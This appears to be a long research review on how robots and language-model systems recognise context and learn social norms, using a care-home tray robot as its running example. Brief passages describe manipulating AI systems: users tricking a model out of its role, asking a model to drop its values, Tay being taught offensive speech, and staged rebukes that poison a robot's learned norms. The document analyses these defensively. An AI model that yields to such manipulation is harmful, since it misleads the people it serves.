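Malle and colleagues describe two ways a robot can activate the relevant norms. It can collect features of its surroundings until one context is clearly the most likely, and then activate all the norms for that context. Or it can skip identifying the context and let single features activate single norms, so that bookshelves activate "be quiet" and somebody else's phone activates "don't touch". The second method relies on the right features occurring together in the environment.

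Suppose the staff hold next year's party in the library. A robot that classifies whole contexts has to choose between "party" and "library". If it chooses "library", it will stay silent and won't offer its colleagues cake, because one mistake about the context gives it a whole set of wrong norms. The builder can add "party in the library" as a new context, but such variants multiply quickly. The right conduct in a patient's room, for example, differs when the patient is alone, when a doctor is there and when there are visitors. A robot that reacts to features does no better at this party, because it associates bookshelves with silence and balloons with conversation, and no single feature settles which norm should apply. The right behavior often depends on a relation between features, such as whose cup is on the table or who is talking to whom.

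Malle and colleagues suggest combining the two. A few conspicuous features activate a few norms, and these norms make one context more likely. The robot then looks for further features that would confirm or rule out that context.

How people activate norms is unknown, but reaction times offer a hint. In the 2021 study, participants took about 1.09 seconds to accept a prescription that belonged to the scene in front of them and 1.33 seconds to accept one from another scene. Seeing the scene had apparently already brought its prescriptions to mind. Prohibitions were slower (1.52 and 1.37 seconds) and showed no such advantage. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues infer that people retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action it forbids. A robot could work the same way, loading prescriptions when it enters a room and checking prohibitions only against actions it is considering. The timings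 don't show whether a scene activates norms as a whole or through the objects in it, such as the bookshelves in a library.

### What vision-language models can recognise

In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that machines could classify objects but could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have since made much of that judgement outdated. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,853 questions about first-person videos of everyday encounters. For each video, the model had to choose the most appropriate of five possible next actions and the best reason for it. The best model got both right 54 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people. Misperception caused fewer than a quarter of the errors that Rezaei and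 colleagues analysed, and most of the rest came from poor judgement about norms.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro would apply a norm that nobody had mentioned. Each of its 550 simulated scenes had an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, that the models could achieve with or without breaking a norm. The evidence for the norm was visible in the scene. The models' plans achieved the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A reminder of the general category, such as "traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. The models almost never avoided private rooms unprompted, but did so in 71.3 per cent of trials when told the rule.

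In further tests, Gemini 3 Pro could usually work out the norm once somebody had picked out the relevant facts. A written description of the relevant objects and their positions, with no mention of any norm, raised compliance from 21.6 to 67.1 per cent. Five general norms from a large database raised it only to 24.5 per cent, though nobody had checked that they were relevant. The larger gain does not show that the model had failed to see the facts, because a person chose what to describe, and that choice is itself a strong hint, much as Lazar says of short written cases. The benchmark also requires some behaviour that not everyone would expect, such as a robot washing a used dish without being asked. None of the models' unprompted plans included this.

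Relations are still harder to recognise than objects, at least in first-person video. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to pick the right caption from several that differed by one word. LaViLa, an earlier model trained on millions of clips of people handling things, scored 74 per cent when the word was a noun and 47 per cent when it was a verb. A robot with that weakness would recognise the resident and the cup but might not be able to tell whether the resident was reaching for the cup or pushing it away.

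Narrowing the task helps, as Malle and colleagues expected. They advised starting with places that contain few contexts, such as a nursing home. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that first works out which paths avoid collisions. A small vision-language model, trained only to make this choice, then picks the most considerate of those paths. In four navigation settings, the robot spent less time in people's personal space than the comparison systems did.

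A small model could also identify the relevant facts and norms for a larger one. Zhao and colleagues trained one to write a short note on the relevant facts in a scene and the norm they suggest. With these notes, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6 to 50.2 per cent. Only about two-thirds of the notes contained the right norm, so a robot in a care home would still need a way to tell when to ask somebody.

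## Using what a language model already knows about norms

A builder who starts from a language model starts with some knowledge of norms already in place. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of human text. Novels, advice columns and online arguments are full of people doing things and other people approving or objecting. To predict such text well, the network has to learn a good deal about which acts draw which reactions. This knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, where nobody can look up a norm such as "knock and wait" as a separate entry.

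In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away stray sweet wrappers but set stray phones aside for their owners. They assumed that a designer would have to write this common sense into a reward function, and would struggle to do so. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reply that a language model already knows which object probably has an owner, so the builder can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They expect different failures, such as a user tricking the system into abandoning its role.

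### Acting by completing a pattern

The same team, most of them at Google DeepMind, think people work in much the same way. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain. The actor takes in the situation, retrieves relevant memories and produces a likely continuation, which becomes the action.

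In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would influence her more than Bob's request and come to mind in many more situations. If the banana were a plate instead, Alice would need no memory to stop her from eating it, because the network already encodes that people don't eat plates.

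Leibo and colleagues describe a person in a social situation as answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They do not claim that people literally ask themselves these questions. On their account, a care assistant knocks because that is what care assistants do at bedroom doors, without comparing the payoffs of knocking and barging in. People can also compare payoffs, but that too is a routine they learn. Economists and managers, for example, learn to list their options and pick the one with the highest expected value, and their colleagues criticise them if they don't.

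### How sanctioning turns a convention into a norm

The theory has to explain five facts about norms: they depend on context, their content is largely arbitrary, they can change fast, people mostly follow them automatically, and people maintain them through sanctions.

Context dependence and automaticity follow fairly directly. Behavior depends on context because everything the actor notices about the situation, including their own role, affects the continuation. Lowering one's voice indoors is automatic because it takes a single, very likely step, whereas deliberation takes a long chain of steps that a distraction can interrupt.

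Leibo and colleagues explain why norms are arbitrary and how they change by starting with conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, the more of an actor's memories of colleagues taking tea at eleven we replace with memories of them taking it at ten, the more likely the actor is to turn up at ten. Either hour could have become the convention. One person who switches adds only a weak precedent, but a sizeable group changes what everybody sees and remembers. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority of about a quarter was enough to switch the whole group to a new convention.

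A convention becomes a norm when there is also a convention of sanctioning people over it. Tea at eleven is a norm if staff regularly remark on colleagues who skip it and newcomers pick up the habit of remarking. Formally, a sanction is information from other people that reverses which of two acts is more likely. Suppose a newcomer would barge into a bedroom with probability 0.6 and knock with probability 0.4. If overhearing a complaint about people who barge in changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the complaint was a sanction. The offender doesn't have to hear it. Telling a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully teaches the friend something about how prime ministers should behave, even though it doesn't punish the prime minister. This fits the evidence that people gossip about offenders far more often than they confront them.

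Leibo and colleagues use "norm" only for conventions that hold across a large group of mostly strangers, not for the narrower conventions of families and friends. A care home falls in between, so the rule about the armchair by the window may not be a norm in their sense, but the tray robot needs to follow it as much as any other rule.

### Norms in the weights and norms in the prompt

Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule, as they do in laws and proverbs. People agree about cases of an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation, but they cannot put the norm into one agreed wording. In their theory, a person stores a newly learned explicit norm as a memory, which has an effect only when recalled. With enough repetition, the norm passes into the long-term network and works without recall. In a language model, the memory corresponds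 to the context, which is the text the model is currently working from, and the long-term network corresponds to the weights.

The distinction between explicit and implicit norms combines two others, whether people can state a norm and where the actor stores it. A norm can be easy to state however it is stored. People can still say "knock and wait" after years of practice have made it automatic. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles in plain words and then train them into the weights, which is why Leibo and colleagues class the method as implicit. Where a norm is stored matters more to a builder, because it determines how to change the norm. Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but changing the weights takes data and further training.

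Whether a norm is in a model's weights or its prompt may also affect which norm the model follows when two conflict. Leibo and colleagues hold that implicit norms usually prevail over explicit ones, and they compare this with the finding that changing a model's weights secures a behaviour more reliably than prompting does. But written instructions can still have a large effect. Leibo and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper that simply asking a model to drop its values often works. In the scenes that Zhao and colleagues simulated, stating the exact rule more than doubled compliance, although more than a third of the plans still failed to follow the stated rule.

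### Whether the theory assumes less than its rivals

The theory's main rival is the rational-choice account, in which people choose whatever brings them the most reward or utility. Leibo and colleagues put Hadfield and Weingast's model in this category. They object that the theorist has to supply the payoffs from outside the model, and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the result. The seller example above has this problem, because a joint boycott deters cheating only if the seller values a unit of next round's money at more than 0.75 of a unit now, and nobody could measure a real seller's patience that precisely.

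Fixed preferences also fit badly with how people acquire tastes and skills. Chilli activates pain receptors, yet people in many cultures learn to prefer it. Hadza bow makers in Tanzania make bows good enough to supply most of the meat in their diet, but when researchers asked them about the design, they did not know some of the trade-offs involved. Most gave reasons such as that this was the Hadza way. This looks more like following a role than solving an optimisation problem.

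Leibo and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue that if pattern completion and rational-choice theories explain the same facts, we should prefer pattern completion because it is simpler. Rational-choice theories assume a mechanism that maximises utility, plus a utility function for every context. Pattern completion is a single mechanism, and it can imitate rational calculation when the context calls for it.

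Counting only the single mechanism makes Leibo and colleagues' theory look simpler than it is. The mechanism runs on a network that has already absorbed a whole culture, and the network's weights contain vastly more outside information than a list of payoffs. The theorist also has to supply the actor's memories and the questions the actor answers. Leibo and colleagues accept that their theory explains less about how culture began. Hadfield and Weingast explain why buyers with no attachment to a rule would go on punishing those who break it, whereas Leibo and colleagues start with people who already have the habit of punishing.

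The two also probably do not explain the same facts equally well. A theory that can account for almost any behaviour, given suitable training text, rules out very little. The boycott model specifies when cheating will return. Leibo and colleagues offer nothing as definite, and they only conjecture that a population will tend to keep its norms and that newcomers will adopt them.

The theory has therefore not been shown to be more parsimonious. It is still a good description of the language models that developers build on, because these models begin as pattern completers trained on human culture. But rewards also shape them, since developers usually then train them by reinforcement learning on human ratings.

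### What each side would have a builder do

A builder who followed the rational-choice account would give the tray robot a goal, a way of predicting who will object to what, and a penalty for each expected objection. The builder would then have to decide how many seconds of delay each objection is equivalent to. If the penalty is too low, the robot will enter without knocking whenever it is in a hurry. Even with a high penalty, it has no reason to knock when it expects nobody to object.

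Under the other theory, the builder starts with a trained model and specifies its role and setting. Leibo and colleagues think many inappropriate replies come from missing context, because a chatbot usually has no information about who is using it or why. They would supply the region, the roles of the people present, the kind of application and any holiday that day. They would put broad prohibitions in the prompt and have the system retrieve further written rules as needed. Finer judgements require changes to the weights. They want each community to adapt its own copy of a shared base model, so that a comedy-writing assistant and a kindergarten teacher's assistant can follow different norms.

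Users would keep teaching the system. It should detect approval and disapproval in ordinary language, including when people criticise one another, because a "sanction now" button would miss too much. Learning from users is risky. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, organised to teach it offensive speech. Leibo and colleagues propose that the system judge whether a user is a trustworthy guide to the norm, and that it not act on newly learned norms until they have passed safety tests.

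A robot built this way may knock even when the corridor is empty, because care assistants do. But its behavior depends on the precedents it sees. If the night staff stop knocking and nobody complains, the most likely continuation is that the robot stops too. Both robots need to notice sanctions, this one because they are evidence of what people here do, and the other because it treats them as penalties.

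### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The second approach works only if the model has learned the right norms, and it largely has for everyday life in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for every scenario.

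The estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the group averages and differed from them by a mean of 0.68 points. All 555 participants were further from the group averages than that. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each closer to the averages than at least 98 per cent of participants.

The comparison favours the models because participants gave their own opinions in whole numbers, whereas the models predicted the average and could use decimals. Someone who disapproves of chewing gum on a bus may still know that most people don't mind. A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), instead asked 320 people to estimate the population's averages. The six models it tested still clearly beat the average person.

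However, the models tend to make the same mistakes. In the 2025 study, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, but all four models put it below 2. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the word has bad associations, although mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. GPT-5 rated reading in church too high, but the other three models rated it much too low, perhaps because the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers. Both explanations are guesses.

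The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates hardly improved them, because the models' errors overlapped. People made larger errors, but theirs overlapped less, so averaging their estimates helped a lot. Combining people with models worked best. In a care home, a few members of staff would be a much better check on a language model than a second model would.

### Ninety societies

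Models do much worse at telling societies apart. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

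The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. Across societies, the average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on everyday acts such as talking or reading a newspaper, whose norms the tray robot will mostly need. The gap may exist because people write more about cultural differences over conduct that some find vulgar.

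All four models were more accurate for more developed societies. Much of this gap, and sometimes all of it, disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios, so the gap may not be mainly due to a shortage of text about less developed societies. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures.

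When the prompt named no society, the models' answers closely resembled those they gave for the United States. This supports the advice to supply context, but the main results show that naming the country achieves little. Prompting in the local language helped modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the measured difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

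The survey's samples were not representative, and about 70 per cent of respondents were students. Asking GPT-5 about students in particular hardly improved its accuracy, so the makeup of the sample probably doesn't explain the result. The results may also understate the models' knowledge of norms, because Eriksson and colleagues did not explicitly switch on extended reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models.

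### What the model does not bring to the care home

A model may not act on a norm even if it could state the norm correctly. The American studies asked directly how appropriate an act was, while Zhao and colleagues gave planners only an ordinary goal, and the planners mostly reached it and ignored the norm. As the prompts became more explicit, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm, and a larger share of the rest involved a trade-off between the norm and the goal. In terms of the pattern-completion theory, a prompt that contains only a goal tends to produce a continuation about reaching goals. A builder could have the planner first answer what kind of situation it is in and what its role is. In the closest method that Zhao and colleagues tried, their small trained model first noted the relevant facts and a likely norm, which brought Gemini 3 Pro's compliance to about half.

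Better prompting cannot retrieve norms that the training text never contained. The training text may well include the fact that care-home residents grow attached to particular chairs, which gives the robot a reason to ask before it seats a visitor. But nobody has written down that the armchair by the window in this home belongs to one particular resident, so the robot will have to learn that from the people in the home, as the care assistant did. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put language models into simulated communities with invented norms, and the best model completed its task without a violation in only 55.3 per cent of test episodes.

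## Learning a group's norms from instruction, behaviour and sanctions

The tray robot has to learn the home's own customs from what people there say and do. Malle and colleagues sort this evidence into four types: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. A learner needs several types because most reveal only some of a norm's three aspects: its content, its prevalence and how strongly people demand it.

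### What each type of evidence reveals

An instruction can convey what a norm requires, how widely people follow it and how strongly they demand it. "Nobody uses a phone at meals here, it's forbidden" conveys all three. But people rarely put up signs about their norms, and they may explain them aloud even less often. Instructions also leave out most of the context. If a colleague tells the robot to knock before going in, the robot still has to work out whether this applies to the kitchen.

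Watching people is a better guide to how common a norm is, at least for norms that require an action. It reveals little about prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. It can also leave a learner unable to tell norms, such as queuing for ice cream, from tastes, such as eating it. Uniformity is one clue, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many ways. A learner can also be misled if it ignores roles. For example, a robot that assumed the same rules applied to everyone in a classroom would wrongly conclude that the teacher keeps breaking them.

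The consequences of an action help distinguish a norm from a preference. Everyone would rather get their ice cream immediately, so people who wait are giving something up, probably because of a norm. An action that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. An unusual action that visibly harms someone has probably broken a prohibition, and the amount of harm roughly indicates how strongly people demand compliance. The robot can't learn how prevalent a norm is from consequences, and to use them it must work out what people wanted and what else they could have done.

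Disapproval is the clearest sign that an act was wrong, and its intensity, from a frown to shouting, indicates how strongly the group demands compliance. Approval is less useful because people mostly praise conduct that goes beyond a norm, not ordinary compliance such as standing in line.

### Phones in the dining room

A newcomer wants to know whether the care home has a norm against using phones in the dining room. From experience of other homes, the newcomer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it does (all numbers in this example are invented). If the norm exists, 95 per cent of people at a meal will leave their phones alone. If it doesn't, 60 per cent still will, because they are busy eating or talking.

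Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the norm exists divided by its probability if the norm doesn't exist. For one person who abstains, the ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.583, which raises the probability only to 28 per cent. For ten people who abstain, the combined ratio is 1.583 to the power of ten, or about 99. The odds rise to 24.8 and the probability to 24.8/25.8, or about 96 per cent.

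Suppose that if the norm exists, a visible breach draws a rebuke half the time. If it doesn't, the same behaviour draws a rebuke 1 per cent of the time, because people sometimes snap at each other for other reasons. A rebuke then multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.5/0.01, or 50. A breach that nobody rebukes multiplies them by 0.5/0.99, or just over a half. Each row of the table starts again from 20 per cent.

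| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people abstain | 99 | 96% |
| One rebuke, ignoring the breach itself | 50 | 93% |
| One breach and the rebuke that follows it | 6.25 | 61% |
| Silence after each of ten breaches | 0.001 | 0.03% |
| Ten people abstain where nobody would want a phone | 1 | 20% |

The third row is lower than the second because a breach is evidence against the norm: 40 per cent of people use their phones when there is no norm, compared with 5 per cent when there is one. The fourth row counts only the silence. Counting the ten breaches too would reduce the norm's probability to almost zero.

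The last row might describe the home's hydrotherapy pool. Nobody would take a phone into the water anyway, so people abstain equally often with or without the norm, and the newcomer learns nothing however many swimmers there are. Abstaining is more informative when people are tempted to use their phones. If only 30 per cent would leave them alone without a norm, as in a long queue, three abstainers would raise the probability of a norm to 89 per cent.

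The calculation also treats the ten people as independent. If they all abstain because the dining room has no signal, they provide no more evidence than the swimmers do.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, although there is a place to return it. Casey, who is watching, either asks Bailey to return the tray or says nothing. Participants considered a tray-return norm less likely once Bailey had left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. They also distinguished norms from desires, expecting the norm to make Bailey more likely to return the tray even if Bailey didn't want to. For this story, the predictions of three Bayesian models that combined norms with desires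 correlated closely with participants' judgments (0.94 to 0.98).

### Learning many rules at once

A real newcomer has to consider many possible norms at once. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that do this in a simulated orchard beside a river. The agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent's appearance shows its role, such as cleaner or farmer.

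The learner assumes that all the other agents know the same set of norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own interests. It can therefore pool evidence from everyone without working out what each agent believes about the norms. If an agent walks around an apple it could have eaten, a norm might explain this, since self-interest doesn't. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that no existing algorithm could learn from such forgone benefits.

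The learner considers 68 possible rules, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining features of the orchard with numerical thresholds. Of these, 31 are prohibitions, such as "don't step onto a square that holds an apple and isn't your property", and 37 are obligations. A typical obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30 per cent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Every rule starts with a probability of 5 per cent.

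After each step, the learner calculates how likely the others' actions would be if a given rule were in force. To do so, it plans from each agent's point of view, with a penalty for breaking the rule, and treats actions that score well in the plan as more likely. Then it updates the rule's probability:

new P(rule) ∝ P(observed actions | rule) × old P(rule)

The phone example works the same way, except that its percentages were given, whereas this learner derives them by planning. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner updates the probability of each rule as if no other rule existed. In the first experiment, it obeyed a rule once the rule's probability reached 95 per cent. The simulation had no sanctions, and the agents complied because Oldenburg and Tan had programmed them to score an action lower if it violated any norm they believed in.

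In this experiment, a single learner watched three experienced agents that followed five of the rules. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error had needed millions. By the end, it had learned 83 per cent of the rules in force, up from 25 per cent a quarter of the way through. But over the same period, the share of its learned rules that were in force fell from 47 to 32 per cent, which means that about two-thirds of the rules it had learned by the end did not exist.

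Some of these false rules were true ones with a slightly different threshold, and others came from coincidence. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, agents rarely moved about while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner sometimes inferred that moving was forbidden above that level. The learner also gave a probability of only about 40 per cent to a real rule, that farmers must pay their cleaner. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the learner often mistook the difficulty of complying for the absence of a rule.

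A second experiment tested whether norms persist after the agents that follow them die. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer who didn't know the norms replaced it. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Every agent follows a prohibition, so a newcomer can learn it from five others, while a new cleaner can learn to clean only from the one other cleaner. A duty that only the night nurse has would be easy to lose for the same reason. The agents in this experiment also chose again every ten steps which of the rules they were unsure about to follow, so they often abandoned long tasks halfway and gave newcomers less to observe.

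Three learners that started without any norms converged on shared ones. They tried out rules they considered possible and treated one another's attempts as evidence for those rules. Many of the resulting rules served no purpose, such as not moving while facing east. Several robots in one care home could adopt pointless rules in the same way if each mistook the others' guesses for the home's customs, which is a good reason to have them learn only from people.

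### When the norms are not shared, or the room is uncertain

Assuming that everyone shares the same norms makes this learning fast, but it fails badly when the group is divided. Suppose the day staff have a norm against phones in the dining room and the night staff do not. The robot watches 20 people from each shift and, in line with the earlier percentages, 19 of the day staff and 12 of the night staff leave their phones alone. If the robot assumes one norm for everybody, the nine people who use their phones outweigh the 31 who don't, and it puts the probability of a norm at 0.3 per cent. If it had watched only the day staff, it would have put the probability at 99.5 per cent. Watching more people from both shifts would push the combined estimate even lower, although half the staff do have the norm.

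The robot could avoid this by considering rules that apply to one shift, just as some of the orchard's rules apply only to cleaners. But it cannot learn a rule that is missing from its list. Oldenburg and Tan suggest using language models to supply starting probabilities for norms, which would make good use of the models' general knowledge.

A newcomer may also have no basis for a starting figure such as 20 per cent. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle) needs no such figure because it uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The method gives each claim about a norm an interval. The lower end is the support for the claim, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. A robot with no evidence has an interval from 0 to 1, so it can distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. When new evidence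 arrives, each end becomes p₁ × its old value + p₂ × its value given the new evidence, where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the new evidence counts.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on people's judgements about what is permitted in a library and a boardroom. Two simulated learners moved from the library into the boardroom. One could always identify which room it was in. Its interval for talking in the library was 0.27 to 0.64, which contains the true figure of 0.42, the share of people who had said talking was permitted there. It had no data on using a computer in the boardroom, so it kept that interval at 0 to 1. The other learner could not reliably identify the room near the doorway and counted what it observed there towards both rooms. Because of this double counting, its interval for talking in the library was narrower, at 0.57 to 0.78, and missed the true figure.

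### Principles from a crossing game

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) started from successful and unsuccessful encounters instead of a list of possible rules. In the study, 96 people played 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some by speeding up or slowing down, and gains 50 by crossing first. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian.

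Yang and colleagues compared good rounds with bad ones and identified three principles, along with a way to measure each. In good rounds, it becomes clear early who will go first, one player claims priority while the other yields, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first, with some extra priority for the vehicle, which has less to lose. They measured the second principle by expressing each player's concern for the other as an angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic). In good rounds, the two angles add up to about 90°.

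Five small language models then took over from human players at 6,924 moments in the recorded rounds. When the prompt only described the game, three of the models had a higher collision risk than people and were no more likely to cross first. When the prompt included the three principles, these models had a lower collision risk than people and still crossed first about as often.

The language models were too slow for live play, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Twenty-four new participants each played 72 rounds against these networks. When the network was based on the three principles, the two players' combined score averaged nearly four times the score with the plain-prompt network, and 43 per cent more than human pairs had scored. But it was only 12 per cent higher than with a network whose prompt put avoiding collisions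 first, so much of the gain over the plain prompt probably came from having fewer collisions.

Networks trained to imitate the human players did worse when the networks played one another. The one trained only on the best rounds did worse than those also trained on poor ones, perhaps because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. This supports storing a rule explicitly, as Oldenburg and Tan's learner does, instead of copying conduct. But the researchers, not the models, found the principles, and the prompts specified when the models should speed up. The scores also don't show whether the players demanded this conduct of one another, so the principles may be useful conventions rather than norms.

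### Rebukes that are rare or unclear

The phone example assumed that half of all breaches drew a visible rebuke. That rate is optimistic, because people often gossip about offenders or avoid them instead. If only 5 per cent of breaches drew a visible rebuke, seeing ten breaches pass in silence would lower a newcomer's estimate of the probability that the norm exists only from 20 to 14 per cent. A newcomer who wrongly expected rebukes half the time would dismiss norms that people hold strongly but enforce quietly.

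A learner can partly make up for this by using compliance and sanctions together. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to do this for norms about which routes agents may take through a network of 35 points. The method updates the odds of each possible norm once for the route an agent took and again for any sanctions along the way. It also allows for a 1 per cent chance of punishment unrelated to any norm.

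When agents broke the norms 1 per cent of the time, the learner accepted 96 per cent of the permissible routes after 20 observations. It still accepted 81 per cent when agents broke them 60 per cent of the time. Two older methods, one relying on violations and the other on compliance, eventually rejected almost every permissible route. But over a third of the routes the learner accepted broke a norm, even though the simulated agents noticed and punished almost every violation.

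Sanctions in this simulation did not indicate which norm the offender had broken, and human sanctions often don't either. If an assistant gets a cold look while using a phone, wearing outdoor shoes and blocking the television, the look is equally good evidence for three different norms. Li and colleagues point out that seeing whether others comply can narrow down the possibilities. If most of the staff wear outdoor shoes all day, the look was probably not about the shoes.

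Language models find such evidence hard to use. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among agents that followed a hidden rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". The agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer also followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response." The newcomer could not learn the rule from a memory of past exchanges alone. A normative module helped, but newcomers that had one also copied the quirks of individual agents, even when the module compared accepted replies with rejected ones.

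### Learning by offending

A newcomer could settle such doubts by breaking one possible rule at a time to see who objects. *SCENE* (2026) partly tests this kind of learning. In its simulated group chats, an AI agent has to infer a hidden norm from how the others behave and how they react to its mistakes. A misjudged joke there is harmless, but a robot does harm if it enters bedrooms unannounced to test whether it may. Malle and colleagues therefore oppose letting robots experiment in real communities. Robots could practise in a virtual home, but building a realistic one may be as hard as programming the norms.

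The robot can still learn from other people's mistakes, or it can ask. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) describes a Pepper robot that asked its human partner in each new scene which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permitted. It stored the answers with the kind of interval that Sarathy and colleagues use. Care home staff would soon tire of a robot that asked about every action in every room, so it should ask only when the evidence is unclear and a mistake would matter.

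### People who teach the wrong thing

Some people will mislead the robot on purpose. A bored visitor might tell it that residents like having their health discussed in the corridor, or stage a rebuke. In the phone example, two staged rebukes would raise the probability of the norm from 20 to 99.8 per cent, because the 1 per cent chance of a rebuke where there is no norm allows for occasional bad temper but not for repeated deception. If the robot knew that this visitor scolds phone users 40 per cent of the time even where there is no norm, each rebuke would multiply the odds by only 0.5/0.4, and two would raise the probability to 28 per cent.

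The robot therefore has to track who supplied each piece of evidence. Sarathy and colleagues' method can weight each source by reliability, although their test gave all sources the same weight. Cranefield and colleagues propose basing such weights on reputation, giving less weight to someone who often accuses trustworthy agents and more to someone who accuses untrustworthy ones. This could lead the robot to ignore people with good reason to complain. For example, if the manager is the most trusted person in the building, the robot would learn to ignore a resident who objects every week that the manager barges in. An attacker could also earn a good reputation before supplying misleading evidence.

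Comparing different types of evidence is a better safeguard. One person can give a false instruction in a sentence, but everyone in a dining room would have to cooperate for days to fake a custom. Organised groups can still manage this, as the users who corrupted Tay showed. Malle and colleagues trust the community to make up for its bad teachers, as it does when children learn norms. That is reasonable in a care home, where staff can find out who taught the robot what, but much less so for a system that learns from anonymous strangers or one whose copies all share what any of them has learned.

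Malle and colleagues also recommend starting a robot with a stock of legal, moral and social norms and then updating them, mainly because observation alone provides too little evidence. Strong starting beliefs also make the robot harder to mislead with false evidence. A robot might start with a one-in-a-million probability that it may discuss residents' health in the corridor. Two staged signs of approval, each as informative as an honest rebuke, would raise this to only 0.25 per cent, but four would raise it to 86 per cent. The robot must therefore be unable to unlearn any norm that has to withstand an organised group, and people will have to change that norm by hand if the home's real norm changes.

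## Handling rules that serve no visible purpose

A robot that infers norms from the consequences of actions will miss rules that people can break without harming anyone. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a fire, and keep finished arrows warm in the smoke unless they are storing them. They also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

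Suppose a designer asks an AI system to learn arrow-making by watching these men. One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their behaviour. The system might conclude that the goal is an arrow that flies straight, and keep only the steps that help. It would still smoke the shaft, since that may make it harder and straighter. It would make good arrows, but it would break the group's rules by not smoking the feathers or keeping the arrows warm.

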